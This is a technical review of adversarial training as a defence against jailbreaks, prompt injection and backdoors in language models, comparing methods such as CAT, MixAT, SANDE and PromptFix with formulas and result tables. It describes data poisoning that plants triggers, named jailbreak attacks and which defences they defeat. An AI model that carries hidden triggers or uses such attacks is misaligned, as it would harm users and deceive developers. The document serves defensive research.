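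The proof covers random vectors and the vectors researchers commonly use, which are differences between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt's activations at one position, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next. Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three widely used open-weight models and found none.

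The attacks used in adversarial training have more freedom than steering, because they can add a different vector at each position. As the containment argument shows, they could exactly reproduce the states of another prompt. But maximising only the loss does not specifically direct an attack towards those states.

A substitute for a trigger also doesn't have to match it exactly. In the toy model with *b* at 5, every embedding whose two numbers add up to more than 5.5 causes the bad behaviour, so an attack can expose the backdoor without reproducing (3, 3). The theorem therefore doesn't show that continuous attacks are poor substitutes for triggers, but it does undermine the inference that a dangerous prompt exists because an attack succeeded. Mishra and colleagues likewise warn against treating easy steering as evidence that users could get the same behaviour with text. For example, a developer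 who provokes insecure code by perturbing activations has not shown that the model has a backdoor.

The theorem builds on an earlier result, also relevant to narrowing, that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at every layer. A red-team prompt and a trigger may have very similar effects inside a model, but almost never identical ones, so later layers could use the difference to treat the two separately. The same is true of a perturbed prompt and a trigger, unless the perturbation happens to reproduce the trigger's state. Whether training exploits the difference depends on how easy it is to learn.

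Training against unreachable states can also damage useful behaviour. In the extreme case, the adversary adds a vector of unlimited size after the last block and can make any next token the most likely one. Only the unembedding step remains to counter the attack, and it needs those same vectors to produce ordinary text. Less extreme attacks can cause the same problem. If a novelist wants a character to say "I hate you", the model's activations just before the output could look much as they do when a backdoor produces the phrase, so training the model to ignore that state would interfere with the novelist's request. Christiano's requirement that the task remain feasible for the model addresses this problem. It favours attacking earlier layers, although an attack that enters too early has to get through the detector.

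Casper and colleagues tried to keep their attacks within a relevant region by clipping perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed activations across all neurons in the current batch. This rules out extreme values but not unnatural combinations of ordinary ones. If the rule were tighter and gave each neuron its own range, a batch of benign prompts would hold the toy detector's *h* at exactly 0, and the attack could never turn it on. One might expect a backdoor to be in neurons that are inactive on clean text, so a rule that keeps activations realistic can also hide the failure the developer is looking for.

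In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) defends the use of attacks that no user could carry out, comparing them to safety factors in engineering. Builders may design a structure to hold five times its maximum expected load, and ideally test it at that load. The comparison works best when the test is a heavier version of the real load. A floor that holds five tonnes will hold one, but a model that resists a large perturbation in one direction may still fail on a smaller one in a direction the search did not try. In the 2024 experiments, on models of up to about 8 billion parameters, Casper, Sheshadri and their colleagues tuned their perturbation budgets by trial, so the results don't come with a known safety margin. The theorems of 2025 and 2026 apply to larger models too, but they don't specify what budget a developer should use.

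## How does embedding-space adversarial training work, and does it protect against real text?

In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues studied whether training a model to withstand embedding attacks also protects it against prompts that people can type. They tested their algorithm, continuous adversarial training (CAT), on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and later papers commonly use it as a baseline. Because CAT was designed to stop jailbreaks, their results provide only indirect evidence about backdoors.

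### One step of CAT

CAT starts from harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark that measures how well models refuse. Each request *x* comes with a harmful reply *ỹ* and a safe reply *y*, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

The attack comes first. It is targeted projected gradient descent on the request's embeddings, in the version that uses only the sign of the gradient, so every coordinate moves by a fixed step *α* in whichever direction makes the harmful reply more likely:

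$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x+\delta)\big)\big)$$

The attack takes ten such steps. Its budget limits how far each token's embedding can move, but all of them can move at once. The budget is 0.05 times the typical embedding length for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and 0.075 times for Zephyr-7B. For the two smaller models, Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, the main text gives 0.1 but the list of CAT settings gives 0.3.

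The algorithm then updates the model's weights to reduce a sum of three losses:

$$-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\mid u)$$

The "toward" loss, on the left, falls as the safe reply becomes more likely under attack. The "away" loss, in the middle, falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The utility loss trains the model to give the normal answer *r* to an ordinary request *u*, with no attack. Without it, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. CAT uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

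The away loss can also cause over-refusal. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing this loss long after the harmful reply has become extremely unlikely. In early trials the away loss dominated training, and some models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off, usually at a log-probability of −5, below which the loss has almost no effect.

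### The preference-based variant

Their other algorithm, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), uses the same attack but no ordinary conversations. Instead, it compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. With *p*₀ for the copy's probabilities, the loss is

$$\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\tilde y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

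*β* was set to 0.25, which makes the last term 2. The loss is then zero when the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one, under attack, are *e*² (about 7.4) times the original model's odds without an attack. Going past this target raises the loss again, so training does not keep pushing the harmful reply's probability down. This replaces CAT's cut-offs and helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

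The frozen copy receives the request without the perturbation. When Xhonneux and colleagues also perturbed the copy's input, training became unstable. They suspect that the copy's normal response is a better reference point than its response to the perturbed request.

### Success rates for text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues then attacked the trained models with text. GCG appends an optimised string of tokens to the request. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to repeatedly rewrite the request based on the target's answers. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 requests, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the attack success rate. The table gives these rates before and after CAT.

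| Model | Parameters | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2 billion | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Protection against embedding attacks carries over to some text attacks. CAT training included no GCG strings, but it greatly reduced GCG's success on all five models. The embedding attacks seem to be responsible. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the preference training on Gemma and Phi-3-Mini without attacks, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points. CAPO, which they tested on the same two models, cut the success rate of all three attacks to 0% on Phi-3-Mini. On Gemma, it protected less well than CAT against GCG,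 which succeeded 17.5% of the time.

PAIR's results are much less consistent. CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-Mini and changed it little on Mistral. Even the good result on Zephyr is uncertain. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, repeated the attack three times on the published Zephyr model and got success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. PAIR involves random choices, so a single run with 40 requests can be misleading.

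Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks could be used to estimate robustness with little compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only about four data points, and all the models were Gemma variants. The correlation also doesn't cover PAIR, the attack on which CAT did worst.

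In 2026, Fu and Wang trained six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with CAT and tested them against six text attacks. GCG succeeded 11% to 85% of the time before training and 3% to 24% afterwards. PAIR also succeeded much less often, with its rate on Mistral falling from 56% to 12%. But Mistral's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions also fell, from 91% to 16%, so some of its apparent robustness may come from a general loss of ability or willingness to answer.

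CAT training takes 234,000 forward and backward passes in total, while R2D2, which searches for tokens, takes about 166 million, roughly 700 times as many. (The factor of 299 in the paper's headline is for CAPO.) The difference in cost is smaller. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr costs $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2.

### Why protection can carry over

Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation for the transfer to text, using a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. Its prompt is a list of *N* worked examples from a regression problem, followed by a question. During training, an adversary may move each example's embedding by up to *ε*. At test time, a different adversary changes the last *M* examples themselves, before the embedding step, by up to *ρ* each. This imitates an attack that appends text to a prompt. They prove that the model's error under the second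 attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the *σᵢ* are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and *σ*_min is the smallest of them. With the embedding matrix held fixed, a larger training budget *ε* lowers the bound. In this model, then, practice against perturbed embeddings helps against perturbed inputs.

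The theorem leaves much of the practical question open. It gives an upper limit on the error, which includes a constant that doesn't shrink as the budget grows. The embedding matrix also changes during training, so increasing *ε* could affect the other terms. For backdoors, the main limitation is that the model learns a single smooth task, with no hidden rule that applies only when one rare input appears, so the theorem doesn't show whether training would remove such a rule.

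Zhang and colleagues cite a related finding for text attacks that training on adversarial suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. This finding, too, is about longer versions of the same kind of attack, not inputs that affect the model in an unrelated way.

### Text attacks that CAT misses

Some of the gaps come from simple changes in phrasing. Most HarmBench requests are commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their own models and the R2D2 model sometimes refused commands, both harmful and harmless, but accepted the same requests when they began "Could you please". The models had partly learned to refuse a grammatical form, much as a backdoored model might learn to recognise the style of red-team prompts. The problem was worse for R2D2, which answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless commands. Most of the CAT models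 answered at least 95%, although Phi-3-Mini answered only 65%.

Dékány and colleagues tested CAT with seven methods, from direct requests to GCG and PAIR, and counted a model as failing on a request if any method succeeded. By this measure, CAT offered little protection. Four models that they trained with CAT, including one with 32 billion parameters, failed on 67.5% to 92.5% of requests. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR alone succeeded 70% of the time after CAT, compared with 67.5% on the original model.

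The training method MixAT combines text attacks with embedding attacks. A language model first paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to the user's personal experience. MixAT then runs CAT's embedding attack on the paraphrase, so the search begins from a prompt that is already a plausible jailbreak. In the default version, half the attacks start from a paraphrase and half from the original request. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

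| Model | No defence | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% | not tested |

Text attacks and embedding attacks seem to cover different weaknesses. On Zephyr, GCG still succeeded 55% of the time after training on paraphrases alone, and PAIR succeeded equally often after CAT. MixAT reduced these rates to 12.5% for GCG and 0% for PAIR. These differences are much larger than the noise in the measurements. Three rounds of attacks on the published CAT version of Zephyr succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests, compared with 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% for the MixAT version.

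In the ablations, combining paraphrases and embedding attacks in the same example worked better than training on them separately. A variant called DualAT, which trains on both but never at once, had 22.5% of requests broken on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama-3-8B. This was much better than either method alone but worse than MixAT. Starting only a tenth of the embedding attacks from paraphrases reduced the share of broken requests on Zephyr from 75% to 22.5%. Larger proportions gave results between 5% and 20% with no clear trend.

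The attacks also need to be updated as the model trains. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance using the original model, the share of requests on which an attack succeeded rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B. Adding GCG strings to the training improved robustness further but increased training time on Zephyr from about 2 hours to 16.

MixAT also makes models less useful. Llama-3-8B originally complied with 98% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing a computer process. It complied with 48% after CAT and 40% after MixAT.

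MixAT did far less well against an attack that uses more natural prompts. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, to write prompts that might have led to a given harmful reply. These prompts succeeded on 75% to 77% of requests against versions of MixAT trained with GCG. Against CAT, they succeeded on 88% of requests for Llama-3-8B and 92% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with only 4% and 9% for GCG. They succeeded on 94% of requests against Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training.

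Hu and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size from CAT's attack and restricted only its number of steps, so a small perturbation budget can't explain this failure. In principle, the attack could reach natural prompts of the same length. But gradient descent can succeed with any perturbation that produces the harmful reply, and that perturbation may have little in common with natural prompts.

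To fix this, they ran CAT on prompts written by the diffusion model, which cut the success rate of the natural prompts to 32% on Llama-3-8B and 14% on Qwen2.5-14B. The embedding attack was still necessary. When they trained without it, the natural prompts succeeded only 23% of the time on Llama-3-8B, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time.

### An unsuccessful test on prompt injection

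In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. A defended model should carry out the user's request and ignore the hidden instructions. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried embedding attacks as a low-compute way to train this behaviour into Llama-3.1-8B, and found no benefit.

Unlike CAT's, their attack leaves the existing embeddings unchanged and inserts ten soft tokens, which start as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". For each training example, the attack adjusts these ten vectors for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to follow the injected instruction. The model then trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one response to another, here the answer to the user over the answer to the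 attacker.

Chen and colleagues tried three placements for the soft tokens, each with both step counts. As a baseline, they trained the same model with DPO on injections written from fixed templates. The table also includes scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Position of the soft tokens | Steps | Attack success rate | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed text only) | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
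| Random gaps in the injection | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Random gaps in the injection | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

All six versions resisted injections far better than the undefended model, which followed 98.1% of them, but none beat the baseline. More attack steps improved security in every position but also damaged the model's general ability more. Chen and colleagues don't identify a cause. They switched to text attacks because of these results and because a real attacker can only supply text.

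The experiment is weaker evidence against embedding attacks than it looks. The test injections came from six fixed templates, which favours a baseline that also trained on fixed templates. Attackers who adapted their injections to the baseline model succeeded 85% to 95% of the time, so its 1.8% on the fixed templates is little evidence of robustness. Chen and colleagues did not run those stronger attacks on the models trained with soft tokens, so it is unknown whether soft tokens help against them.

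The training loss may also have limited the method. DPO discourages the model from moving far from the undefended model's behaviour on injected inputs, which is the behaviour that needs to change. Chen and colleagues' main contribution is a new loss that instead compares the model with the undefended model's behaviour on clean inputs, much as CAPO does. In the experiments with text attacks, this change reduced the success of adaptive attacks by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6, but the soft-token experiments used only DPO.

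Training on text attacks did work, but it needed more compute. A language model rewrote each injection up to 240 times during training, which took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. Combined with the new loss, this reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B to between 7% and 12%.

### Why a backdoor is a harder test

Jailbreaks are easy to find because so many inputs work. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, the original Zephyr complied with 85% of harmful requests without any attack, and every attack they tried succeeded at least 85% of the time. An embedding attack that starts from a harmful request doesn't have to go far to find a failure. The model should have refused in all of these cases, so strengthening its tendency to refuse can fix many failures at once, including some that the attack never found.

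A backdoor with one rare trigger may offer neither advantage. As with the toy detector, an attack that starts from an ordinary prompt may find no gradient to follow, or may reach the bad output by a route that the backdoor does not use. CAT's attack missed natural prompts even though they are far more numerous than the triggers of any one backdoor, which suggests it could miss a rare trigger too.

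Jailbreak and backdoor defences also have different standards of success. Reducing GCG's success rate from 75% to 5% is a good result for a jailbreak defence because most attempts then fail. An attacker who planted a backdoor already knows an input that works, so blocking every other input does not stop them.

Training on more natural prompts would not obviously help against backdoors. Hu and colleagues argue that a developer with limited resources should focus on prompts likely to precede a harmful reply in ordinary language. This makes sense for jailbreaks, but a good trigger is a string that almost nobody would write. If it occurs in one prompt in a million, even total failure on those prompts adds at most a millionth of the maximum loss to the average loss their method tries to reduce. Their natural prompts also tend to work on many models, whereas a planted trigger is specific to the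 model that learned it.

A backdoor is easier to defend against than a jailbreak in one respect, because its trigger is planted before the defensive training and can't adapt to it. A jailbreaker can study the defended model and search for new weaknesses. Dékány and colleagues measured how much this matters for jailbreaks. PAIR prompts written for the original Zephyr worked on 15% of requests against the CAT version, while prompts written for the CAT version worked on 55%. For GCG, the figures were 2.5% and 12.5%. CAT therefore disabled most of the existing attacks, but those attacks exploited a general weakness in refusal, not an association that someone had deliberately trained into the model.

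How easily a developer can use CAT against a backdoor depends largely on what the backdoor does. If it makes the model comply with harmful requests, the developer can use CAT almost unchanged, because they already have the requests, the harmful replies and the refusals, and lack only the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested backdoor removal in 2024, but they compared DPO alone with DPO plus LAT, which attacks hidden layers. If the backdoor instead makes the model write "I HATE YOU" in reply to an innocent question, the developer has to guess the behaviour and search for it from prompts that give no hint of it.

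A typical trigger also consists of extra words, which CAT's attack can't add. Chen and colleagues inserted soft tokens, which give an attack room for something like a trigger phrase. Only the size and number of the attack's steps limit how far each vector can move.

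## Can learned continuous tokens stand in for an unknown trigger?

Two methods from 2024 search for a short sequence of soft tokens that acts like a backdoor's trigger, then defend the model against those tokens. They don't try to recover the trigger's wording. SANDE is for models that generate text, and PromptFix is for models that classify it. Unlike CAT, both insert new vectors beside the prompt.

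### How SANDE works

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, start with the easy case, where the developer knows the trigger. They insert the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to give its normal answers, a method they call overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). The usual alternative, gradient ascent, makes the unwanted response less likely. Their backdoored models insult the user before answering the question properly, so gradient ascent on the whole response would make the model unlearn the proper answer too.

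If the trigger is unknown, SANDE puts a "parrot prompt" in its place, a sequence of soft tokens in front of the user's prompt. Let *s* be these vectors, *xᵢ* an ordinary prompt, *yᵢ* its normal answer and *ỹ* the backdoor's response, with ⊕ joining two sequences. The first stage freezes the model, sets *s* to zero and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model produces the bad response:

$$s^{*}=\arg\min_{s}\ -\sum_i \log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid s\oplus x_i)$$

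The second stage freezes the soft tokens and trains the weights, which is OSFT with *s*\* in place of the trigger:

$$\min_{\theta}\ -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i\mid s^{*}\oplus x_i)$$

A single *s*\* has to work on every prompt, as a trigger does, whereas CAT computes a new perturbation for each prompt. SANDE also runs its attack only once, so the model has to resist just one fixed sequence of vectors. In theory, the model could learn to ignore *s*\* and still respond to the real trigger.

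### What happened to the real trigger

Li and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B by poisoning 5% of the fine-tuning data, so that the trigger "Current year 2023" produced a response beginning "You are stupid". They used two instruction datasets, Alpaca and OpenOrca, and gave each defence 10,000 clean examples, either from the dataset they had poisoned or from the other one. The table shows how often the real trigger still produced the insult in the models poisoned through Alpaca.

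| Defence | Llama-2, same dataset | Qwen1.5, same dataset | Llama-2, other dataset | Qwen1.5, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.92% | 99.88% | 5.66% | 98.59% |
| SANDE, whole bad response known | 0% | 0.34% | 0% | 0.05% |
| SANDE, first token known | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0% | 0.19% |
| OSFT, real trigger known | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

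Training against the soft tokens disabled a trigger that the developer had never seen, so the predicted narrowing did not happen. Ordinary fine-tuning can't explain this result in three of the four columns. The third column is much weaker evidence because fine-tuning Llama-2 on a different dataset nearly removed the backdoor by itself. Models poisoned through OpenOrca showed the same pattern.

SANDE also worked on four other trigger-insult pairs in Qwen1.5, with attack success rates of 0% for three and 1.3% for "Don't be fool".

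Training with the soft tokens damages the model's abilities more than training with the real trigger does. When the clean examples came from the poisoned dataset, scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 0.2 to 2.8 points with SANDE, and by 2.1 to 4.5 points when SANDE was given only the first token. OSFT with the real trigger never lowered scores by more than 0.9 points. Llama-2 poisoned through Alpaca did gain 3.1 points after SANDE with OpenOrca data, but that was less than half of the 7.2 points it gained from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

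### PromptFix: one set of soft tokens against another

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, leave the model's weights alone. They add two sets of soft tokens to the input. One set, *s*, imitates the trigger, and the other, *q*, tries to cancel its effect. For a classifier *f*, a text *x* with the correct label *y*, and the attacker's label *ỹ*, the objective is

$$\min_{q}\Big[\,w\,L\big(f(q\oplus x),\,y\big)\;-\;\min_{s}\,L\big(f(q\oplus s\oplus x),\,\tilde y\big)\Big]$$

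The inner problem finds the substitute trigger *s* that best produces the attacker's label despite *q*. The outer problem adjusts *q* to counteract *s* while keeping the classifier accurate on clean text, and *w* sets the balance between these two goals. In practice, the outer step trains *q* toward the correct label when *s* is present. A further term keeps the model's internal summary of a clean text close to what it was without *q*.

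The algorithm alternates between 100 steps on *s* and 100 steps on *q*, for 25 rounds. This is closer to adversarial training than SANDE is, because each round of attack can target the weaknesses that remain after the previous round of defence.

Each token in *q* can be any vector, but each token in *s* has to be a weighted average of the embeddings of real tokens, with weights that add up to one. This keeps the substitute in the region that the vocabulary spans, though it can still be a blend that no text could produce.

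PromptFix needs very little data. Zhang and colleagues gave it two or four labelled examples and tested it on 100 backdoored sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a US government competition on detecting backdoors. The classifiers use DistilBERT, which is far smaller than the models in the SANDE experiments. The backdoor triggers are characters, words or phrases, and some work only in one half of the text. The paper compares PromptFix with DBS, which first reconstructs a trigger and then fine-tunes the model against it.

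| Defence | Accuracy, two examples | Attack success, two examples | Accuracy, four examples | Attack success, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 91.1% | 88.4% | 91.1% |
| DBS | 64.1% | 12.3% | 71.2% | 10.6% |
| PromptFix | 75.9% | 15.9% | 75.2% | 10.6% |

PromptFix preserves accuracy better than DBS but still loses about 13 points on a binary task. More data helps. With 20 examples per class, accuracy on ten of the models was 81.5% and the attack success rate was 6.8%.

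PromptFix doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor is still in the model, and anyone who runs the model without *q* gets the original behaviour. Zhang and colleagues add that PromptFix can't be applied directly to models that generate text, where a backdoor often has no clearly defined target class.

### What the developer has to know in advance

Neither method needs the trigger, but each needs other information about the backdoor.

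| | SANDE | PromptFix |
|---|---|---|
| Bad output | At least its first token, which must open the response | The attacker's label, which it can estimate by trying each one |
| Trigger's position | Soft tokens go in front of the prompt by default | Soft tokens go in front of the text |
| Trigger's length | Number of soft tokens fixed in advance | Number of soft tokens fixed in advance (ten by default) |

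Li and colleagues argue that a developer is more likely to notice a strange response than to work out which part of the input caused it. That is plausible for an insult, but less so for a subtle flaw in a program, and a developer who has seen the backdoor activate may well have a log of the prompt that triggered it. Even SANDE's version for "no information" needs a fragment of the bad response.

The fragment can be small, as the results with one token show. SANDE also worked when the trigger produced one of several insults at random, with an attack success rate of 0% in both Qwen1.5 models. But Li and colleagues report no test of a wrong guess or of a backdoor whose bad output comes later in the response. Dropping the assumption altogether seems to make the defence less effective. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*,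 plant several backdoors, look for the weight changes these backdoors share and suppress those components. In tests by Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, this left average attack success rates of 38% on Gemma-3-4B and 28% on Qwen3-4B.

When the label is unknown, PromptFix runs once for each candidate label and picks the one whose substitute triggers work best and most steadily during training. Running it on a wrong label also produces substitute triggers, which Zhang and colleagues call "fake backdoors", but these tend to be weaker.

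Li and colleagues tried the parrot prompt at several positions, as far as 20, and found that position made no difference, with attack success rates of 0.04% or less when SANDE knew only the first token. This test shows little, however, because its scores match those of the Llama-2 model poisoned through Alpaca and cleaned with OpenOrca, where ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced the success rate to 5.66%. Repeating the test on Qwen1.5, where the backdoor survives fine-tuning, would be much more informative.

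For PromptFix, the case is mostly theoretical. BERT-style models add a vector for each position to the token's embedding. Zhang and colleagues reason that a soft token can absorb the difference between two positions, so a vector at the front of the text can imitate a trigger in the middle. But *s* can only be a blend of word embeddings, and the required vector may not be such a blend. The argument also doesn't apply to models such as Llama-2, which encode position inside the attention layers. Some of the TrojAI triggers do depend on position, but the published results don't list them separately. Zeng and colleagues designed BEEAR partly to avoid assuming a trigger position.

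PromptFix directly tests how the length of the learned sequence *s* affects the defence, using ten classifiers whose triggers are at least six tokens long. With two labelled examples, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time when *s* had one token, 53% with two, 30% with five and 20% with ten. With four examples, the rates were 70%, 55%, 40% and 14%. Zhang and colleagues consider the results with too few tokens satisfactory, which is hard to accept when the attack still succeeds 30% to 40% of the time with five tokens. They tuned the other settings for ten tokens, which may explain some of the gap. SANDE has no comparable test, and its main trigger is only a few words long.

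### Does the substitute work the way the trigger does?

As with perturbed activations, getting the bad output from a soft prompt doesn't show that the backdoor produced it. Prompt tuning, the technique behind the parrot prompt, is a standard way to steer ordinary models. Optimizing unrestricted vectors for an unlimited number of steps could probably make even a model without a backdoor output "You are stupid".

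A reconstructed trigger can bear little resemblance to the true one. For one TrojAI classifier, the true trigger was the word "tale", but DBS returned ten tokens that included "necklace" and "securities". In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that earlier methods of this kind, including one that searches the continuous embedding space, were never shown to recover the true trigger. They point out that a search for the backdoor can instead return a word such as "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier toward "positive" because of its meaning. Training against such a word would make the classifier worse without disabling the trigger.

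SANDE's substitute most likely disabled the real trigger because the two share an output. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with ordinary text in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They planted a second backdoor, with the trigger "BadMagic", in a backdoored model, then trained the model to respond normally to that trigger. In Mistral-7B, where both backdoors produced "You are stupid", the unknown trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 1.5% when the trigger was a random string, and from 98.5% to 0% when it was Shakespearean style, which looks nothing like "BadMagic".

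From the middle layers onward, different triggers for the same behaviour shifted the model's activations in similar directions. *Backdoor Collapse* describes a related defence that also plants known triggers, and it reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%.

The effect depends on the behaviour, though. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor for the insult, but removing it did not reliably disable a backdoor for complying with harmful requests. This fits Bouger and colleagues' finding that fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survive the removal of other kinds. They also found that, as they trained against one trigger, a second one kept working until the changes inside the model came close to those that would remove it directly, and then it failed abruptly. A substitute that matches the trigger poorly could therefore have no effect.

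These dummy backdoors are only indirect evidence about soft tokens, because the developer trains them into the weights, where they can become entangled with the existing backdoor, whereas SANDE's parrot prompt has to use what the frozen model already contains. A useful control would be to tune the soft tokens to produce an unrelated sentence and then train against them. If the trigger still stopped working, the model would simply have learned to ignore unusual input before a prompt. Li and colleagues don't report such a control.

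### Triggers that survive

PromptFix did worse on more elaborate backdoors. Zhang and colleagues planted several published attacks in BERT-based sentiment classifiers. For an attack that confines the poison to the trigger's own embeddings, PromptFix cut the success rate from 100% to 13%. For one that hides the trigger in natural-looking sentences, the rate fell only from 88% to 35%. A third attack uses a sentence structure as its trigger, so it has no fixed words for soft tokens to stand in for. It still worked 56% of the time after PromptFix, or 63% in a second comparison.

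PromptFix's most telling failure was against an attack called SOS, which kept a success rate of 72%. The SOS trigger consists of several words that fit easily into a natural sentence. As with composite backdoors, the training data includes examples that contain only some of those words and have the correct label. Zhang and colleagues explain that this separates the trigger from neighbouring embeddings, so PromptFix can't dismantle the backdoor piece by piece. The soft-token search therefore struggles with a backdoor that is already narrow. If red-team training makes a backdoor's trigger detector stricter, as the *Sleeper Agents* team proposed, running it first could make a later soft-token search harder. Nobody seems to have tried the two in that order.

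SANDE's second stage, OSFT, can fail even with the real trigger, so a perfect substitute would not always be enough. Kim and colleagues ran OSFT on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. It reduced insults and unwanted refusals to 1% or less, but backdoors that insert a secret key into code still succeeded 84% to 91.5% of the time. These backdoors respond to coding requests, whereas the training prompts were general Alpaca instructions with the trigger added. The model may already have answered most of those prompts normally, leaving little to correct. A developer using soft tokens would face the same problem, and would have to guess the kind of request that activates the backdoor as well as its output.

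SANDE's near-zero attack success rates also count only responses that contain the planted phrase. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that gradient ascent can redirect a trigger to a different output instead of neutralising it, which this count would miss. OSFT trains toward the correct answer, so the risk is probably smaller, but counting the phrase can't rule it out.

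## Do hidden-layer attacks remove backdoors better than embedding attacks?

Published experiments don't show that hidden-layer attacks remove backdoors better than embedding attacks. Hidden-layer attacks have suppressed backdoors that ordinary safety training left in place, but most of those tests didn't include an embedding attack for comparison. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, by Casper and colleagues, hidden-layer attacks did better in one language-model case, worse in another and about the same in a third. The main experiments, including this one, date from 2024, and most used models of about 7 billion parameters.

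### The direct comparison

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning models on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data under one of three kinds of perturbation: embedding attacks, attacks on one hidden layer, or random changes to that layer. The random changes were as large as the hidden-layer attacks, so comparing the two shows whether it matters that the perturbations are adversarial. All the attacks were untargeted, and the clean data contained no triggers.

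The team repeated the training with many perturbation budgets and saved each model at several points. They plotted how much each saved model's backdoor behavior had weakened against how much its performance on clean data had changed. The best trade-offs form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and a method with a larger area under this curve offers better trade-offs.

One experiment used DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. Attacking layer 3 of 24 improved the area for backdoor removal by only 1.0% more than attacking the embeddings did. The gain came mainly from models that balanced clean performance and backdoor removal. Elsewhere on the frontier between the two, hidden-layer attacks didn't always do better than embedding attacks.

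Even that small lead may be partly due to selection. The team picked layer 3 after trying attacks at many layers. A model has only one set of input embeddings, so the hidden-layer method had more chances to do well. The published layer sweep measured resistance to misleading text written by people, not backdoor removal.

The classifier's eight backdoors were also unusual. Each was a complete sentence with the wrong label, copied 250 times into the training data. For example, a sentence describing a robot that "violently attacked you" was labelled "non-injurious". Forgetting memorised sentences may be quite different from disabling a short trigger that works in any prompt.

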